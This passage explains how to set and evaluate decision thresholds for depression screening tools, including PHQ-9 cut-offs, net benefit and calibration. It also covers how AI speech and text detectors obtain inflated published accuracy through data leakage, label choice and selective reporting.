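- A detector that knows nothing should flag everyone. It gives each person the same score, the prevalence p, and half of the F1 for flagging everyone is p / (1 + p), which is always a little less than p.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable predictive model for depression risk in diabetic patients*, used this rule for a screening tool. They trained seven models on survey data from American adults with diabetes and chose each model's threshold by maximum F1, which they considered suited to screening. On the 228 people in the test set, the scores of the model they selected correspond to 19 of 31 cases found, with 65 false alarms. (The paper elsewhere puts the number of cases in the test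 set at 27, which does not fit its scores.)

Four of the other models found no cases, although their AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78 were close to the selected model's 0.77. Flagging everyone in the test set would have given an F1 of 0.24, so a threshold that maximised F1 on that set would have found at least one case. The thresholds must have come from other data, possibly the resampled training set, where depressed people were more common than in the test set.

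### Fixed recall, fixed specificity and fixed workload

A clinic can also set a minimum recall and accept the false alarms that come with it. *Mental health screening in unaccompanied asylum-seeking children* describes cut-offs chosen this way for the Refugee Health Screener, which covers depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The cut-offs, 18 points for moderate symptoms and 25 for severe ones, gave the highest specificity that kept recall at 70% or more. A clinic that sets this minimum accepts missing up to three in ten of the people it is screening for.

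Setting a minimum recall does not limit the number of false alarms. A questionnaire that screens women in prison for mental disorders in general had 74% recall and 72% specificity at a cut-off of 4, according to *Mental health screening tools in correctional institutions*. A prison that required 80% recall would have to lower the cut-off to 3, where recall was 85% and specificity 49%. That would add 23 false alarms for every 100 women without a disorder.

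A minimum specificity limits false alarms but not missed cases. When few people are depressed, it also comes close to limiting workload. At 90% specificity, a test gives 90 false alarms among 900 healthy patients, however many cases it finds.

Other clinics set the workload directly. If the staff can assess 120 patients in every 1,000, they assess the 120 with the highest scores. The scores only need to rank patients well, and a better ranking finds more cases for the same workload. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predicted which patients would return to hospital, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.73. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the one with the higher AUROC predicted many more readmissions and saved more money.

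Under a workload rule, the threshold depends on how many patients the clinic has the budget to assess. If the clinic hires another psychologist, the threshold falls, even though its patients are no more or less ill. A patient with a middling score may be assessed in a quiet week and passed over in a busy one. The rule is still reasonable, because flags that nobody follows up help no one. But a clinic that uses it should also work out the threshold it would choose with enough staff, since the difference between the two is a measure of how much the shortage harms its patients.

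### Working out the threshold from harms and benefits

The alternative is to decide the price first. Let H be the harm of a false alarm, which includes the clinician's time, the patient's worry and any treatment the patient did not need. Let B be the benefit of finding a case, meaning how much better off a depressed patient is when the test flags them than when it misses them. For a patient whose probability of depression is p, the average gain from a flag is:

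gain = p × B − (1 − p) × H

The gain is positive when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × B gives p / (1 − p) > H / B, and solving for p gives the rule:

flag if p > H / (H + B)

When the two sides are exactly equal, flagging the patient or not makes no difference, and by convention the clinic flags them. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold, using "loss" and "profit" for H and B. This threshold is called the threshold probability, the chance of depression at which further assessment becomes worthwhile.

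The threshold depends only on the ratio of B, the benefit of finding a case, to H, the harm of a false alarm, so neither has to be measured in pounds or units of suffering. If finding a case is worth 9 false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

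*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests a practical way to find the ratio. In its example, a doctor would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. A GP could ask how many patients she would send, at most, for a diagnostic interview to find one with depression. If the answer is 20, her threshold is 5%.

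B, the benefit of finding a case measured in false alarms, is easy to overestimate because it depends on what happens after the flag. Suppose a clinic considers treating one case worth 9 false alarms, but only half of the depressed patients it flags ever reach treatment, and the others gain nothing. Finding a case is then worth 4.5 false alarms on average, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. A clinic with a long waiting list for therapy should therefore flag fewer people than a clinic that can treat them promptly. If finding a case brought no benefit, the threshold would be 100% and there would be no reason to screen.

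To use the rule with the PHQ-9, a clinic needs the chance of depression at each score. At 10% prevalence, the chance calculated from the pooled rates is about 5% for a score of 8, 8% for 9, 13% for 10 and 25% for 11, so a 10% threshold gives a cut-off of 10. At 5% prevalence, the chance is only 7% for a score of 10 and 14% for 11, so the cut-off rises to 11. The Youden index would give a cut-off of 10 at both prevalences, because using it amounts to flagging everyone whose chance of depression is at least the prevalence.

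When software reports only a verdict, such as a voice tool that returns "further evaluation recommended", someone at the company has already decided how many false alarms to accept for each case found.

### Net benefit

Harms and benefits can also show whether a test is worth using at all. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit, which counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their relative harm:

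net benefit = true positives / N − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of people tested and t is the threshold probability. The weight t / (1 − t) equals H / B. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars.

The Canadian forecast for 100 patients has 9 true positives, 13 false alarms, 2 missed cases and 76 true negatives. At a threshold probability of 10%, each false alarm subtracts 1/9 of a case, so the form's net benefit is 9 − 13/9 = 7.6 cases per 100 patients, the same as a test that found 7.6 cases with no false alarms. Sending all 100 patients for assessment would find 11 cases with 89 false alarms, for a net benefit of 11 − 89/9 = 1.1, while assessing nobody would have a net benefit of 0.

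The next table repeats the calculation for other threshold probabilities. All figures are net cases per 100 patients.

| Threshold probability | One case is worth | PHQ-9 at 10 or more | Assess everyone | Assess nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 false alarms | 8.7 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 8.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 7.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 5.8 | −11.3 | 0 |
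| 40% | 1.5 false alarms | 0.3 | −48.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 false alarm | −4.0 | −78.0 | 0 |

The form is the best choice only in the middle rows. Its exact limits, 2.6% and 41%, come directly from the two-by-two table.

The upper limit comes from comparing the form with assessing nobody. The form is better if 9 − 13w is above zero, where w is the weight of a false alarm, so w must be below 9/13. This corresponds to a threshold probability of 9/22, or 41%. That is the form's precision, meaning the average chance of depression among the people it flags. A doctor who thinks assessment is worthwhile only when the chance is above 50% would do better to assess nobody than to assess everyone the form flags.

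For the lower limit, compare the form with assessing everyone. Assessing everyone finds the 2 missed cases and adds 76 false alarms, so the form is better if 76w is greater than 2. That corresponds to a threshold probability above 2/78, or 2.6%, which is one minus the negative predictive value. The people the form does not flag have a 2.6% chance of depression on average. A doctor who would assess anyone with a 2% chance should be assessing them too, and then she has no use for the form. (With the unrounded rates, the lower limit is 2.1%.)

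The same arithmetic works for any test with a fixed cut-off. The diabetes model that Li and colleagues selected had 19 true positives, 65 false alarms, 12 missed cases and 132 true negatives, so it is useful only for threshold probabilities between 8% and 23%, a much narrower range than the PHQ-9's.

Comparing screening with assessing nobody is slightly unfair, because doctors still diagnose people without a test, sometimes wrongly. *An economic evaluation of universal and targeted case-finding strategies* modelled 600,000 pregnant women in England. Asking all of them two short questions, followed by the PHQ-9, produced 16,154 fewer false positives than leaving diagnosis to ordinary GP visits.

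### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, usually with one line for each test or model. The line for assessing nobody is flat at zero. The line for assessing everyone starts at the prevalence, here 0.11, and falls to zero when the threshold probability reaches that value. The reader decides which threshold probabilities are reasonable and then looks for the highest line in that range. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate cancer curve at 20% because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy.

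When the comparison is with assessing everyone, the difference can be expressed as assessments avoided. At a threshold probability of 10%, each missed case counts as much as 9 false alarms. The PHQ-9 avoids 76 unnecessary assessments among the 100 patients but misses 2 cases, so the gain is 76 − (2 × 9) = 58. This is equivalent to avoiding 58 unnecessary assessments without missing anyone.

The net benefit curves for several PHQ-9 cut-offs would cross. With the pooled rates at 10% prevalence, the cut-off with the highest net benefit is 7 at a threshold probability of 5%, 10 at 10%, 11 at 20% and 13 at 30%. At 5%, a cut-off of 8 is practically as good as 7. No cut-off is best for everyone, and two doctors may disagree about the right one because they disagree about how bad a false alarm is.

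### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The cost-based rule compares a patient's probability of depression with a threshold, so it fails if the model's output isn't an accurate probability. For example, training on equal numbers of depressed and healthy people inflates the predicted odds about eightfold where 11% of people are depressed. A clinic that sets such a model's threshold at 10%, intending to accept at most 9 false alarms per case, will flag people whose real chance of depression is as low as about 1.4%. Among people right at the threshold, there will be about 72 false alarms per case.

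A test with a fixed cut-off avoids part of this problem because its net benefit can be calculated from counts of true and false positives, without predicted probabilities, as in the 100-patient PHQ-9 example. If a model reports a probability for each patient, its net benefit also depends on how accurate those probabilities are. A decision curve shows the effect of any errors in them, provided the people in the evaluation resemble the clinic's patients.

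Few studies of interview-based detectors have checked calibration. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) did so for a model that combines sound, transcript and measured features of speech and language from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. On the 47 test interviews, the model had an AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Its decision curve lay above the curves for assessing everyone and assessing nobody.

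These results are encouraging but uncertain. To measure calibration error, researchers group people with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share who are depressed. With only 47 people, the groups are tiny, and in a group of ten, one more or one fewer depressed person changes the observed rate by 10 percentage points.

An average can also hide a failure in part of the sample. At the same threshold, the model's rates correspond to finding all 7 depressed men but only 1 of the 7 depressed women, with 3 false alarms among the men and none among the women. Weber and colleagues connect the gap to differences in voice pitch. Whatever the cause, the threshold gave a different balance of missed cases and false alarms for each sex, and a clinic using it would miss most of its depressed women.

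Net benefit is highest at low threshold probabilities for nearly any model, and for assessing everyone, because false alarms carry almost no weight there. Weber and colleagues also report this pattern and suggest that the model may be especially valuable for finding patients early. But the evidence of value is how far the model's line lies above the better of the lines for assessing everyone and assessing no one.

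A clinic would need to make two further corrections before using a curve like this. The first is for how common depression is among its patients. A score of 40% that is accurate in a group where 30% are depressed corresponds to about 15% where 10% are. The second is needed because the model predicts a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, not depression itself. At the rates for the 100 screened patients, a 50% chance of a positive questionnaire would mean only about a 22% chance of depression, if the model added no information beyond the questionnaire result.

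In October 2026, *Multimodal AI for Same-Session Estimation of PHQ-9 Screen-Positive Status* (Kiuchi, Kashihara and colleagues) reported much less favourable results from a stricter design. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they looked at the main results. Counsellors had interviewed 103 people in Japanese by video for about 30 minutes each, and 24 of these people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The models used voice, facial expression and words. The simpler of the two main models had an average precision of 0.30, against 0.23 for guessing. A benchmark that used only whether the participant was in the adult group or the group aged 11 to 17 reached 0.33, because 45% of the younger group screened positive and only 18% of the adults did. The differences between the models and the benchmark were too uncertain to show which was better.

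Kiuchi and colleagues measured calibration by its slope. A slope of 1 means that the model's probabilities are spread out by the right amount, and a slope near 0 means that the real chance of depression hardly rises with the score. After the team tried to correct the probabilities, the slopes of the two models were 0.10 and 0.09. If one patient's score is 40% and another's is 20%, the first patient's odds of screening positive are 2.7 times the second's according to the scores, but a slope of 0.10 means that they are really only about 1.1 times as high.

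The 95% intervals for the slopes ran from about −1.1 to 1.5 and from −1.2 to 1.6, so the study could not rule out either good calibration or none at all. The team estimated that it would need about 6,400 people to measure the slope with reasonable precision, more than 60 times as many as it had. It did not derive a threshold. Smits similarly advises measuring how well a test ranks people in early development, when it does not yet need a cut-off.

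### High recall for screening, high specificity for diagnosis

Many clinicians follow a rule of thumb that a screening test should have high recall and a diagnostic test high specificity. Smits gives the usual reasoning. A positive screen leads only to a conversation with a doctor, so a false alarm does little harm, while a missed case may go untreated for months. A positive diagnosis leads to treatment, so the clinician should be sure before making it. In the cost-based rule, H is therefore small for screening and large for diagnosis.

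In screening, however, H may not be small. Lang and colleagues point out that practices would have to evaluate everyone who screens positive, in many cases unnecessarily, which leaves less time for patients' other health needs. They also expect some overdiagnosis, in which people receive a diagnosis that doesn't help them.

The best cut-off can change a lot with the size of H. Paulden, Palmer and colleagues (2009), in *Screening for postnatal depression in primary care*, modelled women screened six weeks after giving birth with the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale questionnaire. At first they assumed that a woman wrongly identified as depressed would have three GP appointments, four home visits from a health visitor and one from a psychiatric nurse before anyone noticed the mistake, at a cost of £414. The most cost-effective cut-off was 16. When they assumed that a GP would spot the mistake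 in a single consultation costing £25.50, the cut-off fell to 10.

The first version cost £41,103 for each additional year of life in full health, above the usual British limit of £20,000 to £30,000. The second cost £29,186, near the top of that range, so neither gave strong support for screening. Paulden and colleagues conclude that whether screening is good value depends largely on the cost of managing false alarms. A cheap, accurate second test after each flag would lower that cost.

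B is also uncertain, because clinical trials have not established that depression screening benefits patients, as Levis and colleagues note. High recall is worth pursuing only if the people identified by screening end up better off.

The objection to using a strict cut-off for diagnosis is that it does the most harm where depression is common. In a clinic where half of the patients are depressed, a PHQ-9 cut-off of 15 would have 96% specificity at the pooled rates, but one in three of the patients it did not flag would be depressed. These patients came or were sent to the clinic because something was wrong.

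The rule of thumb also does not separate the consequences of a flag from the prevalence of depression. If the consequences stay the same, a higher prevalence calls for a lower cut-off, because a given score is then more likely to mean depression. For a threshold probability of 20%, the pooled rates give a cut-off of 11 where 10% of patients are depressed and 6 where half are. These exact numbers would not hold in a psychiatric clinic, where other illnesses raise the scores of people without depression. Still, a specialist who chooses a strict cut-off needs to justify it by the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because a high prevalence is a reason to be less strict.

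### Two cut-offs with an uncertain zone

A single cut-off of 10 groups a patient who scores 10 with one who scores 25 rather than with one who scores 9. Clinics can avoid this by using two cut-offs. People below the lower one need nothing further, people at or above the upper one go straight to a full assessment, and people in between get a cheaper follow-up, such as a phone call from a nurse or a repeat test in two weeks.

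Each cut-off follows from its own threshold probability. Suppose a practice thinks a nurse's call is worthwhile if the chance of depression is at least 5%, and wants to book a full assessment without a call if the chance is at least 30%. At 10% prevalence, the PHQ-9 cut-offs are 7 for the call and 13 for the full assessment.

| PHQ-9 score | Patients per 1,000 | With depression | Chance of depression |
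|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 617 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 7 to 12 | 253 | 28 | 11% |
| 13 or more | 130 | 67 | 52% |

Compared with a single cut-off of 10, the practice books 130 immediate assessments instead of 220 and completely misses 5 depressed patients instead of 15. But it must also make 253 phone calls, and the result depends on how well the nurse can tell the 28 depressed patients in the middle group from the 225 others. If she does no better than chance, the calls only add a delay. If the calls are never made, those 28 patients are missed as well.

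An uncertain zone can make a tool look better than it is. If its developers leave out the people in that zone and calculate the error rates on the other 747, recall is 67/72, or 93%, and specificity is 612/675, or 91%. Both are higher than the 85% that the same questionnaire reaches with a single cut-off, but only because the calculation omits the quarter of people who are hardest to classify. A buyer needs to know what share of people the tool left undecided and how many of them were depressed.

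## Why published rates are often too high

Researchers can inflate a published rate by leaving undecided patients out of the calculation. Where they set the cut-off, what they count as depression and whose recordings they use can also inflate it, but less visibly.

### A cut-off chosen on the data that measure it

Suppose a researcher gives the PHQ-9 and a semistructured interview to 100 patients, and the interview identifies 10 cases. The pooled recall at a cut-off of 9 is 89%, so there is a 31% chance (0.89^10) that all ten score 9 or more, giving a recall of 100%. If she recommends the cut-off because of this result and reports its recall from the same patients, she will report 100% for a cut-off that would miss about one case in nine in later use.

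Levis and colleagues measured this bias on real questionnaires. They treated the 44,503 pooled records as a complete population, in which a cut-off of 8 had the highest Youden index and a recall of 80.4%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, each representing one published study, and repeated this with samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 people. In each sample they picked the cut-off with the highest Youden index and compared its recall with the population's 80.4%.

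| People per study | Average error in recall, best cut-off in each study | Average error in recall, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

With 100 people per study, the "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and fell between 7 and 9 in only 45% of studies. With 1,000 people, it ranged from 5 to 11 and fell between 7 and 9 in 79% of studies. Average specificity stayed within 1 point of the true value at every sample size, partly because each sample had about nine times as many people without depression as with it, so chance affected specificity less. Fixing the cut-off in advance removed nearly all the bias, even in the smallest samples. The estimate from a single small study could still be far off, but it was too high as often as too low.

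The 100 real studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their best cut-offs ran from 3 to 18. Levis and colleagues also cite a review of 172 studies, 76% of which found a best cut-off other than the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for the kind of patient they had studied. Chance in small samples can produce the same spread, as it did in the simulated studies, which all drew on the same population. Researchers often explain such results by differences between patient groups instead.

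Besides the cut-off, developers of AI detectors can choose the model and its inputs. They can also get a different result by running the same program again, because training and data splitting depend on random numbers. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues ran one simple voice classifier 50 times, changing only the seed (the value that starts the random number generator), and got accuracies from 50% to 76%. A team that reported only its best run would have reported an accuracy about ten percentage points above the average. Of the 25 speech studies that Sha and colleagues re-examined, only one used several seeds.

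Picking the best of many models on a small test set also makes published rates too high. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) built 96 versions of a detector for E-DAIC and ranked them twice. They first used cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test group, training on four fifths of them, scoring the remaining fifth and rotating. They then ranked the versions on the 56 people in the official test group. The version that came first in cross-validation was 20th on the official test, and the version that came first on the official test was 41st in cross-validation. When Ishikawa and Duke resampled the 56 test participants, the official test winner kept first place in only 32% of the samples.

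Many researchers do not use a separate test group. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 studies that estimated depression severity on DAIC-WOZ, and found results for a held-out test set in only 20. The others relied on the development interviews, also called the validation set. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* gives two examples of how those results can mislead, both for models that read only the participants' words. The first model had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.85 on the 35 development interviews but 0.59 on the 47 test interviews. The second had 0.71 and 0.68. Choosing between them by their development scores would have meant picking the model that did worse on new people.

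Developers can avoid inflated rates by fixing the threshold, along with everything else, before looking at the test participants' data. When data are scarce, they can do this for one participant at a time. Ishikawa and Duke used the language model GPT-OSS to estimate the probability of depression from each E-DAIC interview. They set one participant aside, found the threshold with the highest macro-averaged F1 on the other 274, applied it to the one they had set aside, and repeated this for all 275. The thresholds stayed between 0.13 and 0.17, far below the customary 0.5. Recall was 67% and specificity 73%, much lower than many published results, but no participant's data had influenced the threshold used to classify them.

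### Questionnaire scores as the truth

Even a careful test measures only how well a detector agrees with the labels in the test data, and those labels may be wrong. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review of language-based detectors in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC or datasets derived from it, where the label is usually based on a PHQ-8 score. Labels in other datasets are often weaker. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, 2026) reviewed 201 studies in which language models judged people's mental health from text. Only 64 named a standard psychiatric tool or classification, 30 used a version of the PHQ, and 17 used labels from trained clinicians. In 137 studies, the researchers either did not explain their labels or used their own methods, such as searching posts for keywords or noting which forum they came from.

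A PHQ label is therefore better than most, but it would count 22 of the 100 patients in the Canadian forecast as depressed instead of 11. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025) report in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* that the share of people above the cut-off can overstate prevalence two- or threefold where depression is rare. The count is also hard to correct afterwards. When the researchers tried this for 8,301 American adults, using the questionnaire's known error rates and a strong assumption about how common depression is, they estimated a prevalence of 4.1% at a cut-off of 12, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 8.2%.

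Diagnostic interviews also differ in whom they classify as depressed. The PHQ-9's best cut-off is 10 against semistructured interviews but 8 against fully structured ones. Fully structured interviews seem to diagnose depression in some people who do not have it, and these people tend to score lower on the PHQ-9, which lowers the best cut-off. Wu, Levis and colleagues report in *Major depression classification based on different diagnostic interviews* that, in each of three earlier analyses, the fully structured CIDI and the brief MINI both tended to misclassify major depression compared with the semistructured SCID.

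The effect can be large. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for detection of major depressive disorder*, 176 patients in Dutch general practices were diagnosed with major depression using the CIDI. Their median PHQ-9 score was 9, so a cut-off of 10 would miss at least half of them.

*Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared the PHQ-9 with the CIDI interview in 4,483 German adults. It scored the PHQ-9 by counting symptoms, as the diagnostic criteria do, instead of adding up points. The PHQ-9 identified 2.7% of people as currently depressed and the CIDI 3.9%, but only 1.5% met both definitions. A program that reproduced the PHQ-9 results perfectly would have a recall of 38% and a precision of 55% against the interview.

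### What agreement with the PHQ-9 says about depression

One voice tool has reached about 71% recall and 74% specificity with the PHQ-9 as its label. Its rates against a diagnostic interview depend on the questionnaire's errors as well as its own. Assume first that the two kinds of error are independent, so that the tool flags 71% of the people who score 10 or more and 26% of the others, whether or not they have depression. The PHQ-9 has 85% recall and 85% specificity against interviews. Of the people with depression, 85% score 10 or more and 15% do not, which gives:

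recall = 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 0.26 = 64%

Of the people without depression, 85% score under 10 and 15% do not:

specificity = 0.85 × 0.74 + 0.15 × 0.29 = 67%

At 10% prevalence, precision would be 18%, when the published rates would suggest 23%.

The tool's errors are unlikely to be independent of the questionnaire's. A model trained on questionnaire results is scored as correct when it copies them, even when the questionnaire misses someone like the retired teacher or wrongly flags someone like the warehouse worker. If the tool flagged none of the cases that the questionnaire missed, its recall would fall from 64% to 60%.

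If the published rates held for the 100 patients, the tool would flag about 16 of the 22 who screened positive. Only 9 of those 22 have depression, so at least 7 of the 16 flags counted as correct would be false alarms shared with the screening, however good the tool was at recognising depression.

The errors could also make the published rates too low. If the teacher's voice revealed what she left off the form, the tool would flag her, and the study would wrongly record a false alarm. In the 100-patient group, the published rates are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 25% to 100% and a true specificity from about 62% to 72%. Only interviews with the people in the study can narrow these ranges.

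Published rates are most inflated when the label and the recording come from the same conversation. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes two interviews with each of 110 people recruited at a university. One asked directly about the symptoms of depression and supplied the label. The other covered their life history, including school, work, relationships, sleep and health. GPT-4 Turbo judged from each transcript which symptoms a person had. From the symptom interview, it found 88% of the symptoms present, with 90% precision. From the life history interview, it found 40%, with 37% precision.

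The team then compared the model's severity estimates with PHQ-9 scores, which had not been used to set the label. The correlation was 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history, so the symptom interview no longer had an advantage. Li, Hussain and colleagues conclude that a test on the symptom interview shows whether a model scores answers as a clinician would, but not whether it can recognise depression when nobody has asked about it.

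### Clearly ill patients and healthy volunteers

A study that compares patients from a psychiatric ward with healthy volunteers leaves out most of the people who are hard to classify. Leaving them out changes the test's error rates, which depend on the range of illness and health among the people tested. This change is called a spectrum effect.

In an invented example, a detector finds 95% of severe cases but only 60% of mild ones. It wrongly flags 5% of healthy volunteers, but 30% of people who have chronic pain, anxiety or insomnia without depression. A study that included only severe cases and healthy volunteers would report 95% recall and 95% specificity. In a clinic where half of the cases are mild, and 40% of the patients without depression have one of those other conditions, recall would be 78% and specificity 85%. If 10% of the clinic's patients had depression, precision would be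 36% instead of the 68% that the study's rates suggest.

Spectrum effects can also make a published rate too low. In the survey that Köse and colleagues used, 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, fewer than a specificity of 85% would produce. They conclude that specificity is higher in the general population than in the pooled studies. A plausible reason is that many of those studies recruited medical patients, whose illnesses produce some of the same symptoms as depression.

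Sha and colleagues tested voice detection on a more ordinary mixture of people. They used the Bridge2AI dataset, which contains recordings of patients at US specialty clinics, made in varied real-world surroundings. Of the 773 patients with a depression score, 100 screened positive. The best of the standard classifiers had a recall of 49% and a specificity of 59%, which is close to guessing. This result does not rule out voice detection, because it comes from one dataset and from classifiers that used only eleven measures of sound and speaking rate. But several of those measures had looked promising in earlier research.

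### The same speaker in training and test sets

Speech researchers often cut an interview into many short clips, because models need more examples than 189 interviews provide. If they assign the clips to training and test sets at random, the same person's voice ends up in both. A model can then give the right label just by recognising the person, as with records copied before the split.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much accuracy on DAIC-WOZ rises when the same people appear in the training and test data. They tested every model on the same 714 clips from 38 people and always trained on 5,117 clips. The training clips either all came from other speakers or included 714 different clips from the 38 test speakers. A fine-tuned speech model had an accuracy of 97.7% with the overlap and 58.7% without it. Labelling everyone as healthy would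 be about 70% accurate if the test speakers had the same share of depressed people as the whole group.

Models that were better at identifying speakers tended to score higher on depression detection when the same speakers appeared in the training and test data. The fine-tuned model's internal features were enough to identify which of the 38 speakers was talking 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. Yeh and colleagues also trained a version that was discouraged from encoding who was speaking, but its accuracy on speakers not in the training data rose only to 62.4%.

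It is less clear how often this mistake has inflated published results. Danylenko and Unold found it in 6 of their 66 studies and could not rule it out in another 16 because the descriptions lacked detail. Sha and colleagues classed 12 of their 25 studies as leaking data or at high risk of it, though for two of the 12 the only evidence is that the training and validation curves look suspiciously alike. The 12 scored about the same as the other 13, with an average Youden index of 0.57 against 0.56, calculated from the rates that Sha and colleagues list. Either leakage did not raise the scores much, or the other 13 had problems of their own.

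Accuracy can also hide the effect of speaker overlap. When Sha and colleagues let the same speakers appear in both the training and test data for a simple classifier, recall rose from 42% to 60%, but accuracy rose only from 65% to 67%, because specificity stayed the same and most clips came from people without depression.

Researchers can prevent the leak by dividing the people before dividing the recordings. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) describes a typical version. Software assigns all of a participant's clips to the same group, either training (60%), validation (20%) or testing (20%), and keeps the share of depressed people similar in each. The researchers then use the test group once for each set-up.

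### Interviewer questions that give away the label

An interviewer's questions can reveal whether a participant was labelled depressed, even when the model has never encountered that participant before. In DAIC-WOZ, a person controlled the virtual interviewer, Ellie, choosing from 191 set prompts in response to what participants said. If a participant mentioned a depression diagnosis, Ellie would ask follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could classify participants from Ellie's side of the conversation alone.

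Two kinds of model were trained on 107 interviews and evaluated on the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The counts below are the ones that match the models' F1 scores.

| Model and input | Macro F1 | Depressed participants found (of 12) | False alarms (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participant's words | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| Longformer, Ellie's words | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
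| Graph network, participant's words | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| Graph network, Ellie's words | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |
| Graph network, flag only if both agree | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |

The last score was the highest anyone had reported on this dataset from text alone, and Burdisso and colleagues got it by deliberately exploiting the flaw. The graph network given Ellie's words relied on a short stretch in the second half of the interviews, where she asked about past mental health problems. A Longformer given only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, as high as with the whole interview, and one given only the first half scored 0.60. In a clinic, such a model would mostly detect that the interviewer already suspected something.

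This does not mean that Ellie's words are better evidence than the participants'. For the graph network, the results on the two differ by a single false alarm. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* also reports results for the 47 test interviews, where the graph network scored 0.62 on Ellie's words and 0.59 on the participants', while the Longformer scored 0.53 on Ellie's and 0.68 on the participants'. Much of the 0.88 must therefore have come from choosing the best set-up on the development interviews, and Ellie's prompts account for only part of the inflation.

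The shortcut found in DAIC-WOZ also appears in the ANDROIDS corpus, which contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. The interviewers were told to say as little as possible, but a Longformer still scored 0.98 using only the interviewers' words, compared with 0.79 using only the participants' words. The graph network drew on questions about family, work and the past week.

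Developers can avoid the shortcut by training only on what the participant says, but many do not. Danylenko and Unold found interviewer speech in the input of 28 of their 66 studies, and could not tell whether another 17 included it.

Participants' own words still depend on what the interviewer asked. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages from the same E-DAIC participants, some full of talk about symptoms and others with almost none. Their text model's probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy passages, while their audio model's probability hardly changed. A text model can legitimately use what people say about their symptoms, but a patient who comes in for a blood pressure check may not mention any.

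A test on data from a different source can expose several of these problems at once. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt a published detector for Chinese interviews. Its F1 was about 0.95 on its own dataset, with no participant in both the training and test sets. They applied it, with its threshold unchanged, to 36 people from MODMA, another Chinese dataset. Its macro-averaged F1 there was 0.265, the same score a program would get by giving all 36 people the same answer and being right about 13 of them. The AUROC was 0.67, so the detector still ranked people somewhat better than chance. A clinic could reset the threshold using its own patients' results, but that would not restore the AUROC of 0.98 that the detector had on its original dataset.

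## What AI depression tools have scored

A detector can fail on people from other places, as the one Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt did, so a published score helps a clinic most when it comes from patients and conversations like the clinic's own. But the pooled reviews mostly cover volunteers and research interviews, and only a handful of studies have used recordings from ordinary care.

### Pooled reviews

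*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105 studies of software that detects depression from speech. Many of these studies ran several algorithms on the same recordings. For each measure, the review took the highest and lowest values from each study and averaged the highs and lows separately. The last row below applies the averaged recall and specificity to a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed.

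| | Average of the lowest values | Average of the highest values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 81% |
| Recall | 63% | 84% |
| Specificity | 60% | 83% |
| Precision | 64% | 81% |
| Precision at 10% prevalence | 15% | 35% |

The right-hand column may not describe any single detector, because a study's best recall and best specificity can come from different algorithms. Its 81% precision also depends on the share of participants who were depressed, which averaged 45.9% in the 57 studies that reported it. About half of the 105 studies took their depression labels from the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 questionnaires, and a third used the DAIC-WOZ dataset.

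For written and transcribed words, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, accepted only studies whose labels came from a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9. They also left out models developed solely on public datasets. That left 15 models from 11 studies, with samples of 77 to 749 people. The team turned each model's recall and specificity into a correlation, r, between its flags and the label. The usual formulas are:

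odds ratio = recall / (1 − recall) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π

r = d / √(d² + 4)

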